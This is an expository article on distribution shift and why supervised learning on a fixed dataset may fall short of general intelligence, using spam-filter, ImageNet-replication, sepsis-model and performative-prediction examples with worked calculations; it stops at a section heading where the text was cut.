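# Distribution shift as a limit on supervised learning toward general artificial intelligence

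## Supervised learning, its guarantee and the argument from distribution shift

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from examples that pair an input with the output it should produce. Email services use it to catch spam, banks use it to flag doubtful payments, and the first stage of training a language model is also a form of it. A model that does well on enough examples is mathematically guaranteed to do about as well on new cases, provided that they come from the same source as the examples, but in practice they seldom do. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the source of the training cases and that of the cases the model later handles. Some researchers conclude from it that supervised learning cannot by itself produce general intelligence, which is roughly the ability to cope with whatever problem turns up, as people do, instead of with one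 kind of task. How far that conclusion holds depends on exactly what the guarantee covers.

### Learning from labelled examples

To train a spam filter, someone collects $N$ messages and labels each one as spam or not spam. The message is the input $x$ and the label is the target $y$. The filter is a function $f$ that computes a prediction $f(x)$ for each message using many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ scores the prediction against the label. The simplest one gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

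Training means changing the parameters until the loss is low. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, a paper on what deep learning implies about human learning, describes the standard procedure, gradient descent: start from some setting of the parameters, compute which small change would reduce the loss most, make that change, and repeat many times. (The 0-or-1 loss moves in jumps, so engineers train on a smooth substitute and keep the count of mistakes for testing.) The quantity that training pushes down is the average loss on the sample,

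$$\hat R_N(f) = \frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(f(x_N), y_N)}{N}.$$

Nobody needs a filter for messages that already carry a mark. The owner wants few mistakes on mail that has yet to arrive. To express this, theorists treat messages as random draws from a probability distribution $P$, which gives every possible pair of message and mark its chance of turning up. The expected error is then

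$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)].$$

Nobody can compute this number directly because $P$ is unknown. Learning theory is largely the study of how well the sample average approximates this number.

### What the guarantee covers

The link between the two numbers rests on the i.i.d. assumption (for "independent and identically distributed"): all cases, past and future, are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The simplest result concerns a filter that nobody changes once the test begins. Each fresh message is then like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "mistake" with probability $R_P(f)$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of such tosses strays from its expected value, gives

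$$\Pr\left[\,|\hat R_N(f) - R_P(f)| \ge \epsilon\,\right] \le 2e^{-2N\epsilon^2}.$$

With $N = 10{,}000$, the right-hand side equals 5% when $\epsilon = \sqrt{\ln 40 / 20{,}000}$, or about 0.0136. So if the filter misfiles 3% of 10,000 fresh messages, its true error lies between about 1.6% and 4.4%, with 95% confidence. Four times as many test messages would halve the margin. The calculation uses no information about $P$, so the same margin would apply to medical scans or bank payments.

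The guarantee can hold even when the training sample lacks many of the distribution's rare cases. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Google DeepMind, explains that a case too rare to appear in the training set is equally rare at test time, so mistakes on it barely change the average error.

A filter's score on its own training messages is a different matter, since training selected the filter for doing well on exactly those messages. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, sets out the textbook repair, which is to demand a bound that holds at once for every filter that training might have picked. With $|\mathcal H|$ candidates and an accepted failure chance of $\delta$, the margin becomes

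$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal H|) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

For a million candidates, 10,000 messages and 95% confidence, this comes to about 3.0 points, compared with 1.4 for a single fixed filter, which is a modest increase for so many candidates. A neural network, however, has infinitely many possible settings, so theorists instead count the ways it could label a finite set of cases. Zhao points out that the resulting bounds are often useless for modern networks, because these can have far more parameters than training examples and can even fit random labels. Such networks still often do well on new data, and worst-case counting does not explain why. In practice, the guarantee for a large model therefore comes from the plain Hoeffding calculation on test cases not used in building it.

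Getting from that test to the error in daily use still takes two steps. The measured average stands in for $R_P(f)$, and the mathematics above justifies this. Then $R_P(f)$ stands in for $R_Q(f)$, the expected error under the distribution $Q$ of the mail that the filter will really handle, and only the assumption that $Q$ equals $P$ justifies that. When the distribution changes, it is the move from $P$ to $Q$ that fails. Zhao writes the damage as a separate term:

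$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f).$$

A larger test set from $P$ pins down $R_P(f)$ more tightly and gives no information about $\Delta$.

Made-up numbers show how big the extra term can be. Suppose 2% of the old mail is in Portuguese, and the filter misclassifies half of it but only 2% of everything else. Its overall error is just under 3%, and a test on 10,000 old messages would measure that accurately. For a new customer who gets 40% of her mail in Portuguese, the error is about 21%, even though the filter has not changed and repeating the old test would again give about 3%.

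### Three kinds of shift

A distribution over messages $x$ and marks $y$ can be factored in two ways. The first is $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$, the chance of a message times the chance that such a message is spam. The second is $P(x,y) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$, the overall share of spam times the chance of this wording among spam. The standard names for shifts depend on which factor changes and which stays the same.

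| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | In the spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x) \neq Q(x)$ | $P(y\mid x) = Q(y\mid x)$ | A new customer gets mostly Portuguese mail, but old and new customers would agree on which messages are spam |
| Label shift | $P(y) \neq Q(y)$ | $P(x\mid y) = Q(x\mid y)$ | Spam rises from 20% to 60% of all mail, while spam and honest mail each read as before |
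| Concept shift | $P(y\mid x) \neq Q(y\mid x)$ | Nothing need stay the same | A customer changes jobs, and a newsletter she once wanted becomes junk |

These shifts cause different problems. Under covariate shift, the correct rule stays the same, so a filter that had learned it for all inputs would need no change. Errors arise because the filter learned the rule well only for the kinds of input that had many training examples.

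Label shift changes $P(y\mid x)$, since any given message is more likely to be spam when more of the mail is spam, but simple arithmetic can correct for this once the new share of spam is known. If the filter gave a message a 50% chance of being spam when spam was 20% of the mail, Bayes' rule raises that to about 86% when spam is 60%.

In concept shift in the strict sense, the meaning of a label changes, so the old labels become wrong for some messages and collecting more like them does not help. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives as examples the diagnostic criteria for mental illness and the names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States.

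Zhao warns against applying these labels without checking that the supposedly stable factor really is stable. A surge of spam, for example, usually brings new wording, so the correction for label shift would rest on a false assumption. Spammers also deliberately rewrite their messages to get past the filter. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) lists such adversarial shift as a fourth form beside the usual three, and treats brittleness under shift as the known weakness of narrow AI. The same paper observes that a person currently handles each form, by watching the monitoring dashboard, retraining the model on new data, noticing a pattern in the errors, or analysing the attack. Much of a deployed filter's adaptability therefore comes from its maintainers.

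### Narrow and broad senses of the term

So far a person has supplied every target. This is supervised learning in the narrow sense, which covers only a small part of what modern systems do. Rothschild argues for a broader reading, on which a label is any target against which training can score a prediction, whatever its source. The archive of emails would then provide labels even if nobody had marked it, because a model can be trained to predict the next word of a message, with the word the sender wrote as the target. Image generators learn in a similar way. Engineers add a known amount of random noise to pictures, and the model learns to predict the noise. György and colleagues define labels just as broadly, as anything one wants to predict.

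Next-word prediction is how a language model's training begins. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, gives the objective of this pre-training stage. With $w_t$ for the word (strictly a token, a word or piece of one) at position $t$ of a text, and $\theta$ for the parameters, training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right],$$

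where the average runs over the collection of training texts. It is the same scheme as the spam filter's, with a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next word.

The broad sense of supervised learning can cover too much. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by rewarding what it does, such as winning a game or writing a program that passes its tests. Rothschild sees supervised learning in RL too, because some RL methods train a network to predict future reward, using the network's own later estimates as targets. He concedes that almost any learning problem counts as supervised if an evaluative signal is enough. The argument from distribution shift depends on whether the dataset is fixed. In pre-training, someone gathers the examples beforehand and nothing the model does changes them, whereas in RL the model's own attempts generate the data.

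The two senses also explain part of a public disagreement. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, said on a podcast in September 2025 that "Supervised learning is not something that happens in nature." Rothschild, who quotes him, agrees that this is true of the narrow sense, since animals do not receive labelled training sets. He adds that a brain which constantly predicts its next sensation and corrects itself would be doing something very close to supervised learning in the broad sense.

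Current language models are trained with both fixed data and RL. Pre-training is followed by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on worked answers written by people or other models, and then by RL or training on human preferences between answers. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes these pipelines as increasingly elaborate. For example, the recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) has eight stages after pre-training. It starts with SFT on 9.01 million samples, followed by RL for reasoning, coding and following instructions, three more stages that train tool use, and finally RL from human feedback. The paper describes the SFT stage as more than a warm-up, reporting that it "sets the floor RL builds on".

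Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) can alternate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, describes how DeepSeek-R1, an open model known for its reasoning, went through SFT, RL, SFT and RL again. Its developers built the second SFT dataset by selecting the best outputs of the model after its first round of RL. Training on that dataset is supervised in form, but it relies on examples that a model first found by trial and error.

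### The argument

With these terms in place, the argument from distribution shift runs as follows.

1. The guarantee of supervised learning covers only the training distribution.
2. No finite dataset comes from the distribution in which a general agent must act.
3. Outside the training distribution, the data do not settle the right answer.
4. A general intelligence must answer well there.

So supervised learning on a fixed dataset is not enough for general intelligence.

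The claim about the guarantee is the most secure of the four because it only restates the conditions of a theorem. Geisa, Mehta and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning*, trace the i.i.d. assumption through the classical theory and then drop it. They define a learning task with one distribution for the training data and another for the evaluation, so ordinary supervised learning becomes the special case in which the two are the same. They add that the task is solvable only if the two distributions are related in some way.

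A learner can still succeed without the guarantee, and a mismatch between the training and test distributions can even help. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) studies the learning of Boolean functions, rules that turn a string of zeros and ones into a single zero or one. It shows that an efficient learner may be able to learn a class of such rules from a well-chosen training distribution but not from one identical to the test distribution. However, someone has to know enough about the rule to choose that training distribution.

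The claim that no finite dataset comes from the right distribution is partly about the world and partly about what developers can know. György and colleagues stress the second part, arguing that even if some distribution generates all the future inputs to a general-purpose system, its developers do not have access to it. Instead, they collect data that appear to have good coverage, test the model on benchmarks, find a gap, add data to fill it, and train again. György and colleagues see this endless patching as a symptom of the mismatch between the statistical method and the developers' actual goal.

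The premise that the training data do not settle the answer would clearly hold if the old mail had contained no Portuguese. Two filters could then agree on every training message and disagree on every Portuguese one, and the training data would give no reason to prefer either. If Portuguese were merely rare, the data would carry a little information about how to classify it, and the premise would hold only to a degree.

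The demand on a general intelligence is the least firm of the four premises because it depends on what "well" means. For deductive reasoning, György and colleagues require a correct answer to every well-formed problem, a standard known as exact learning. But they accept that good performance on new data of any origin is impossible where only data define the right answer, as in image recognition. People also make mistakes in strange situations. If "well" means about as well as a competent person, the premise requires much less than perfection, and the argument is weaker.

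The conclusion follows if "not enough" means that the training examples cannot, by themselves, account for right answers in unfamiliar cases. It does not follow that a model trained this way will get those answers wrong. When two rules fit the data equally well, the learner still prefers one of them. This preference, called its inductive bias, may happen to favor the rule that also holds in unfamiliar cases. A defender of pure supervised learning can therefore accept all four premises and still bet that the model's inductive bias will lead it to right answers, which is a question for experiment.

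This weak conclusion concerns only one way of training. It does not rule out a system reaching general intelligence through RL, through learning that continues after deployment, or by some route nobody has tried. The leading language models already combine fixed datasets with RL, so the conclusion does not apply to them as a class.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend the much stronger conclusion that general AI is impossible. Their argument describes supervised learning as the tool behind all large language models and so leaves out RL. The four premises do not establish that general AI is impossible unless one adds that nothing else can supply what a fixed dataset lacks. That addition needs its own defence, because humans also learn from finite experience and are still the standard example of general intelligence. György and colleagues accept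 most of the reasoning above, but they hold that learning which is correct on every input is possible and that researchers should design algorithms to achieve it.

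## Why a finite dataset differs from the world

The premise that no finite dataset comes from the distribution in which a general agent must act combines two kinds of mismatch, one harmless and one serious. The harmless one is chance variation between a sample and its own source. For example, ten tosses of a fair coin often give six heads or four, but this mismatch tends to shrink as the sample grows. The serious one arises when the sample comes from a different source than the cases the model will later handle. Collecting more data from the same source does not reduce the difference between the two sources.

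About 2% of the spam filter's old mail is Portuguese. A sample of 10,000 of those messages will nearly always be between 1.7% and 2.3% Portuguese, and a sample of a million between 1.97% and 2.03%. Sampling more of the old mail therefore doesn't bring the share closer to the 40% in the new customer's mail.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues for a limit on how far developers should optimise general-purpose AI. It groups both mismatches under "estimation error" and notes that the law of large numbers removes this error only with an unlimited supply of i.i.d. samples, whereas real datasets are finite, often biased and not i.i.d. For the premise, it is better to keep the two mismatches separate, because collecting more of the same data reduces only the sampling error.

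### Rare cases

Suppose for the moment that the source is right, so that training and deployment distributions are identical. Rare cases still cause trouble. Sort the messages into kinds, such as invoices from plumbers or reminders from Polish libraries. The *missing mass* of a sample is the total probability of all the kinds that it does not contain. In other words, it is the chance that the next message belongs to a kind absent from the archive. If kind $k$ has probability $p_k$, then $n$ independent draws all miss it with probability $(1-p_k)^n$, and the expected missing mass is

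$$\mathbb{E}[M_n] = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^n.$$

Berend and Kontorovich (2011) point out in *The Missing Mass Problem* that the missing mass matters in almost any sampling from a large set, such as fish in a pond or words in a language.

Nobody knows the $p_k$, so the formula cannot be applied directly. Alan Turing found a way round this during his wartime work on the Enigma cipher, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Take one message out of the archive at random and check whether its kind still occurs among the $n-1$ messages left. It will be gone exactly when that kind had occurred only once. If $K_1$ kinds occur once, the chance of this is $K_1/n$. Since the draws are independent, the removed message is just like a new one arriving after the others, which gives the Good-Turing estimate:

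$$M_n \approx \frac{K_1}{n}.$$

Kind $k$ appears exactly once with probability $np_k(1-p_k)^{n-1}$, so the expected value of $K_1/n$ is $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^{n-1}$. This is the expected missing mass for a sample of $n-1$ messages, which exceeds the value for $n$ messages by at most $1/n$.

If 300 kinds of message each occur exactly once in an archive of 10,000 messages, an estimated 3% of new messages (300 divided by 10,000) will be of kinds for which the filter had no training example. The archive's owner can calculate this without knowing how many kinds exist. If the filter misfiles half of these messages, they add 1.5 percentage points to its error rate.

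*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) shows that no method can estimate missing mass to within a given percentage for every possible distribution. Good-Turing succeeds for heavy tails, where many rare kinds share much of the probability, but fails for geometric distributions, where each kind is rarer than the last by a constant factor. The estimate also depends on how finely one sorts messages into kinds. If every exact text counts as its own kind, nearly all messages occur once and the missing mass is close to 100%, yet a decent filter still works because it generalises across texts. Missing mass therefore matters only for kinds so distinct that examples of other kinds help little. Finally, $K_1/n$ estimates the missing mass under the old distribution, so it gives no information about the new customer's mail.

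### How slowly the tail shrinks

Suppose that the $k$-th commonest kind has probability $p_k = Ck^{-a}$, with $a > 1$ and $C$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. A sample of size $n$ contains kind $k$ about $nCk^{-a}$ times. Kinds for which this number is well above 1 are almost certainly in the sample, and kinds for which it is well below 1 are mostly absent. The boundary lies where $nCk^{-a} = 1$, at $k^* = (Cn)^{1/a}$. Adding up the probabilities beyond it gives

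$$M_n \approx \int_{k^*}^{\infty} Ck^{-a}\,dk = \frac{C}{a-1}(k^*)^{1-a} \propto n^{-(1-1/a)}.$$

The cut at $k^*$ is crude, but a more careful sum changes only the constant in front.

| Tail exponent $a$ | Missing mass falls as | Effect of 100 times more data | Data needed for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $n^{-0.67}$ | 22-fold cut | 32 times as much |
| 2 | $n^{-0.5}$ | 10-fold cut | 100 times as much |
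| 1.5 | $n^{-0.33}$ | 4.6-fold cut | 1,000 times as much |
| 1.25 | $n^{-0.2}$ | 2.5-fold cut | 100,000 times as much |

So if the archive grows from 10,000 messages to a million, its missing mass falls from 3% to 0.3% when $a = 2$, but only to about 1.2% when $a = 1.25$. Whether more data solves the problem of rare cases therefore depends on $a$, which differs from one subject to another.

A finite list of kinds is easier to cover. With $N$ kinds and $n$ examples, the expected missing mass is at most $N/(en)$, where $e \approx 2.718$, because each kind contributes at most $1/(en)$. For 1,000 kinds and a million messages, that is below 0.04%. This is why a narrow task, such as sorting parts on an assembly line, can stop producing new kinds of example, but nobody has a finite list of kinds for conversation or street traffic.

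### Why long tails force memorisation

Rare kinds also give a learner reason to memorise some of its training data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. The class "bird", for example, contains many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. He assumes that a learner may do badly on a subpopulation until its training data include at least one member. When the distribution of subpopulations has a long tail, many of them have exactly one member in the training data. That example might belong to a subpopulation with a frequency of around $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, and then memorising its label helps the learner classify other members. It might also be an outlier or mislabelled, and the learner cannot tell which from a single example. To come close to the lowest possible error,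 it therefore has to memorise the labels of all these single examples, including some that are wrong.

Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 kinds and $n = 50{,}000$ training examples, with frequencies proportional to $1/k$ (the case $a = 1$, which works only for a finite list). About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, so by the Good-Turing estimate the missing mass is also about 17%. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess on a missing kind is wrong nine times in ten, so the lowest error any learner can reach is about 15%. Each one-off example that a learner fails to fit adds at least $0.47/n$ to its expected error. A learner that guesses on all of them instead of memorising them has an error about 7 percentage points above the minimum.

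Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the idea on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the training images. They measured how strongly an image was memorised by how much more likely networks trained on it were to classify it correctly than networks trained without it. For about 32% of the images, the difference in probability was at least 0.3. Removing all of those images from the training data lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing a random set of the same size.

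That difference is modest, and the removed images included outliers and mislabelled images as well as useful rare examples. Links between individual training and test images are better evidence. Feldman and Zhang found 1,462 test images, 2.9% of the test set, on which accuracy depended noticeably on particular memorised training images of the same class. For 1,298 of them, it depended on just one photograph that somebody happened to upload.

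Methods that protect privacy by preventing a network from memorising individual examples give a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost without memorisation. Feldman cites an experiment in which such training reached 98% accuracy on handwritten digits, against 99.2% without the protection. On the more varied house numbers of the SVHN dataset, accuracy was 82.7% with the protection and 92.8% without it.

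A model may still handle an unseen kind correctly. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of rare features. Where this happens, missing mass overstates how much unseen kinds reduce the model's accuracy.

### Collecting the same data twice

So far we have assumed that the data come from the right source. This is hard to achieve in practice, as Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* when they tried to build a second ImageNet test set by the original recipe. They collected photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, because objects such as cars and mobile phones had since changed in appearance. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then looked at grids of 48 candidate images and picked those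 that showed a given category, such as goldfish. At least ten workers judged each image. The share who picked it is its *selection frequency*, a rough measure of how easy the image is to recognise. For each category, the team chose ten new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the old ones, and checked the result by hand.

The models tested lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. Recht and colleagues equated the loss with about five years of progress in the field. They repeated the test for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, and found drops of 3 to 15 points.

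Chance cannot explain this, since 10,000 images give a margin of error of about one point. Another possible explanation was overfitting to the old test set, which researchers had used for years to choose between models. If they had tuned their models to that set, each gain on it should have brought a smaller gain on the new one. Instead, each point gained on the old set was accompanied by a gain of 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. Recht and colleagues admit that overfitting might have lowered every model's score on the new set by the same amount, which this comparison would not reveal. Their preferred explanation is that the new images came from a slightly different distribution.

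Three test sets provided direct evidence that small choices matter. They came from the same pool of candidates and differed only in how strongly the workers had to agree.

| How the team chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every image | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

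All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs, and a person glancing through them might not notice any difference in quality.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to the matching step. Ten votes give only a noisy estimate of how recognisable an image is. Most candidates from Flickr were poor examples of their category, so a high score was often due to chance. The original ImageNet images had already passed a quality check, so an equally high score was more likely to be accurate.

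Engstrom and colleagues compare this with two piles of coins, one of coins rigged to land heads every time and one of fair coins. If you toss every coin ten times and keep the fair coins that show ten heads, their record matches that of the rigged coins, but they will land heads only half the time on later tosses.

To check, the team asked 40 new workers about each image. The original images had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, whereas the new set had been slightly ahead in the earlier survey. The team then estimated how the models would have performed if the two sets had truly matched. Simple reweighting cut the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7, and a standard correction for the remaining noise cut it to 4.6. Their most detailed model left 3.6 points unexplained, plus or minus 1.5. Repeating the original matching with only five votes per image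 increased the drop from 12 points to 14, as expected if noisy votes were the cause.

Scoring may also account for some of the drop. An image of a desk with a laptop and a mug has several correct labels, but the standard test accepts only one. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues tested 315 models and accepted any valid label (*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, 2024). The drops were then 0–11 points instead of 6–14, and for 78 models the drop was under one point. On a measure that requires a model to find all the valid labels, the drops were 0–6 points.

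Anzaku and colleagues attribute this to the new set having far more images with several valid labels, 48% compared with 16%. That comparison is shaky because the two sets of revised labels came from separate projects. An earlier hand count of 1,000 images from each set, which they also cite, found a much smaller difference, 34.4% and 30.0%.

The replies show that image classifiers are less fragile than the 11-point loss suggested. But a careful team that had the original instructions and tried to sample the same distribution still ended up with harder images, because ten votes per photograph were too few. The statistic they had used to prevent this mismatch did not reveal it, and collecting another million images by the same procedure would have reproduced it.

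### From one hospital to another

Moving a model to a new place brings larger differences. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not, so a coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that the model missed two-thirds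 of the sepsis patients and often raised false alarms.

Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan press release *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers conceded that Epic's analysis was not wrong. The two sides had defined the onset of sepsis differently, and Epic relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Part of the gap in reported accuracy therefore came from a change in what counts as a right answer, which is closer to concept shift than to a change of patients.

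The model's performance also depended on the patients. A later comparison of nine hospitals in one network found worse results where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's summary, *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC of this first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across published outside tests.

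In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which uses a different type of model. Hospitals can adjust its parameters to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it through 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

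| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC, new version | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Even after local adjustment, catching the same share of cases required an alarm threshold of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory. A hospital that copied its threshold from another would get a very different mix of missed cases and false alarms. A different rate of sepsis would by itself change the share of alarms that are correct. In Michigan, the model caught 60% of cases and wrongly flagged 17% of other patients. If both figures stayed the same at a hospital with MetroHealth's 1.8% rate of sepsis, about 6% of flagged patients would have sepsis by Bayes'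 rule, compared with 13% in Michigan.

The new version is clearly better, but the study cannot show why, because Epic had changed the type of model and addressed earlier criticisms of its method, and every site had also tuned the model locally. Wong, Currey and colleagues say they cannot judge how it would perform without local tuning. Even with a large national dataset, each hospital still needs to test the model on its own patients before relying on it, as they advise.

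### How models age

A model can also become outdated while it is used in the same place, because conditions there change. Measuring this requires comparing the same model's errors at the same place over time, which the sepsis figures do not allow. The old version's results of 0.65 to 0.84 at four sites in 2023–2025 are no worse than the 0.63 from the 2021 study, but the patients and scoring methods differ, so the comparison cannot show whether the model became outdated.

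A small calculation shows why stockpiling data does not keep a model young. Suppose that spam now makes up about 20% of the mail and that its share has been rising by 0.05 points a day. The owner gets 100 messages a day and estimates the current share from the last $T$ days. A short period gives a noisy estimate. A long one gives an estimate that is out of date, because the average over $T$ days describes the mail of $T/2$ days ago. The expected squared error is roughly

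$$\frac{0.16}{100\,T} + \left(\frac{0.0005\,T}{2}\right)^2,$$

where 0.16 is the variance of a single message's label, $0.2 \times 0.8$. The sum is smallest at about 23 days, with a typical error of one point. A full year of mail contains 16 times as many messages and gives an answer about 9 points too low.

More data would help if they were recent. With ten times as much mail per day, the best period shrinks to about 11 days and the error halves. A model that nobody retrains doesn't benefit, because its estimate stays where it was on the last day of training, and its error grows by 0.05 points every day.

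This case is easy because the trend is steady, so the owner could spot it and extrapolate. A sudden change, such as a new disease or type of fraud, has no earlier trend to extrapolate. The owner can then either keep a large archive of outdated data or start again with a few recent cases.

### When the model changes its own data

Sometimes a model's own predictions cause the shift. Perdomo and colleagues gave this the name *performative prediction* in 2020. Maier and colleagues offer recommendation systems as the standard example, since suggestions change what people watch or buy, and these choices then become the next training data. They add that the effect grows with a system's influence on the world. In symbols, the fixed deployment distribution $Q$ gives way to a distribution $D(\theta)$ that depends on the model's parameters, and the error that matters is

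$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)].$$

The parameters $\theta$ now appear twice. Changing them alters the predictions and also the cases on which the predictions have to be right.

Suppose a bank lends to a group of similar customers and charges more interest when its model predicts more defaults. Higher repayments cause some customers to default, so if the model predicts a default rate of $p$, the actual rate is $4\% + 0.6p$. In the past, the bank set its interest rate as if 5% of customers would default, and 7% did. A model trained on those records predicts 7%, so the bank raises its interest rate, and 8.2% default. After retraining, the model predicts 8.2%, and 8.9% default. With further retraining, both rates approach 10%, the point at which the prediction matches the outcome.

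Ten million old loans would establish the 7% beyond doubt, but the first prediction would be just as wrong. The bank also needs to know how customers respond to its rates, which it can learn from two rounds of lending at different rates. When the prediction rose from 5% to 7%, defaults rose by 1.2 points, which gives the factor of 0.6 and, by algebra, the final 10%. An archive collected under one policy cannot provide this information, because the bank has to change its rates and observe the result.

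The final model predicts defaults accurately, but its predictions help cause them. If the same customers had been treated as a 5% risk, 7% of them would have defaulted. A test of predictive accuracy would not reveal this effect, because the model would pass.

A prediction can also cause its own error. A navigation app that forecasts a 40-minute trip on the motorway sends drivers elsewhere and leaves the motorway quiet. Suppose a forecast of $t$ minutes leads to a real trip of $66 - 1.2t$ minutes. A forecast of 40 then produces a trip of 18 minutes. If the app next forecasts 18, drivers return to the motorway and the trip takes over 44. The swings get wider with each update, although a forecast of 30 would have been correct. With a milder response, $45 - 0.5t$, the same procedure gives trips of 25, 32.5 and 28.75 minutes and eventually settles at 30. In this simple setting, retraining settles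 only if a one-minute change in the forecast changes the trip by less than a minute.

The sepsis model may have had this kind of influence. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and Wong, Currey and colleagues used such orders to decide which patients had a suspected infection. The alerts could therefore have helped create the labels that made the model look accurate. The researchers were somewhat reassured that recorded sepsis rates had not changed noticeably from earlier years. The hospitals had also been using alerts from the old version, so the switch was less disruptive than introducing alerts for the first time would have been. The researchers describe such drift as a widely recognised problem with no standard solution.

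In a bank or a hospital, a model's decisions take months to affect the cases it sees later. For a system that acts step by step, such as a self-driving car, this happens within seconds, because each action determines what the system has to deal with next.

### Which causes more data can cure

More data from the same source reliably reduce sampling error. They also reduce missing mass, though a heavy-tailed distribution can require an impractical amount of data. They do not correct a biased collection procedure or make last year's mail representative of this year's. Those problems require data from a different procedure, a different hospital or a more recent month. Accounting for performative effects requires data from the model's own deployment, preferably under more than one policy.

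Yet extra data can sometimes repair the damage from a shift without removing the shift. Suppose the mail archive grows from 10,000 messages to a million. Portuguese still makes up 2% of it, compared with 40% of the new customer's mail. But the archive now holds about 20,000 Portuguese messages instead of 200, which may be enough to learn what Portuguese spam looks like. If the filter's error on Portuguese falls from 50% to 4%, the new customer's overall error falls from 21% to about 3%. This is the best reply to the premise, and it is why enormous training sets are attractive. A training set with the wrong proportions can still produce an accurate filter, provided that it contains enough examples of every kind of message and that the right answers have not changed.

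The reply depends on the *support* of the training distribution, the set of cases to which it gives a probability above zero. If the old mail stream contains no Portuguese, a million messages from it won't contain any either. The same goes for weather more extreme than any in the records. György and colleagues describe developers who keep finding gaps and patching them. Each patch extends the support, but only after somebody has noticed what was missing.

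## What training data leave undecided

Two rules can agree on every training case and disagree elsewhere. This is the basis for the premise that training data do not settle the right answer in unfamiliar cases. Counting the rules that fit the data shows how much the data leave undecided.

Suppose a spam filter looks at only three features of a message: whether it contains a link, whether the sender is in the address book, and whether it mentions money. That makes eight kinds of message. A filter is a table that marks each kind as spam or not, so 256 filters are possible. A labeled archive that covers six of the kinds rules out all but four filters. Two of the four mark the seventh kind as spam and two do not, and the same is true of the eighth. A million more messages of the first six kinds would not rule out any of these four filters.

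### The no-free-lunch theorem

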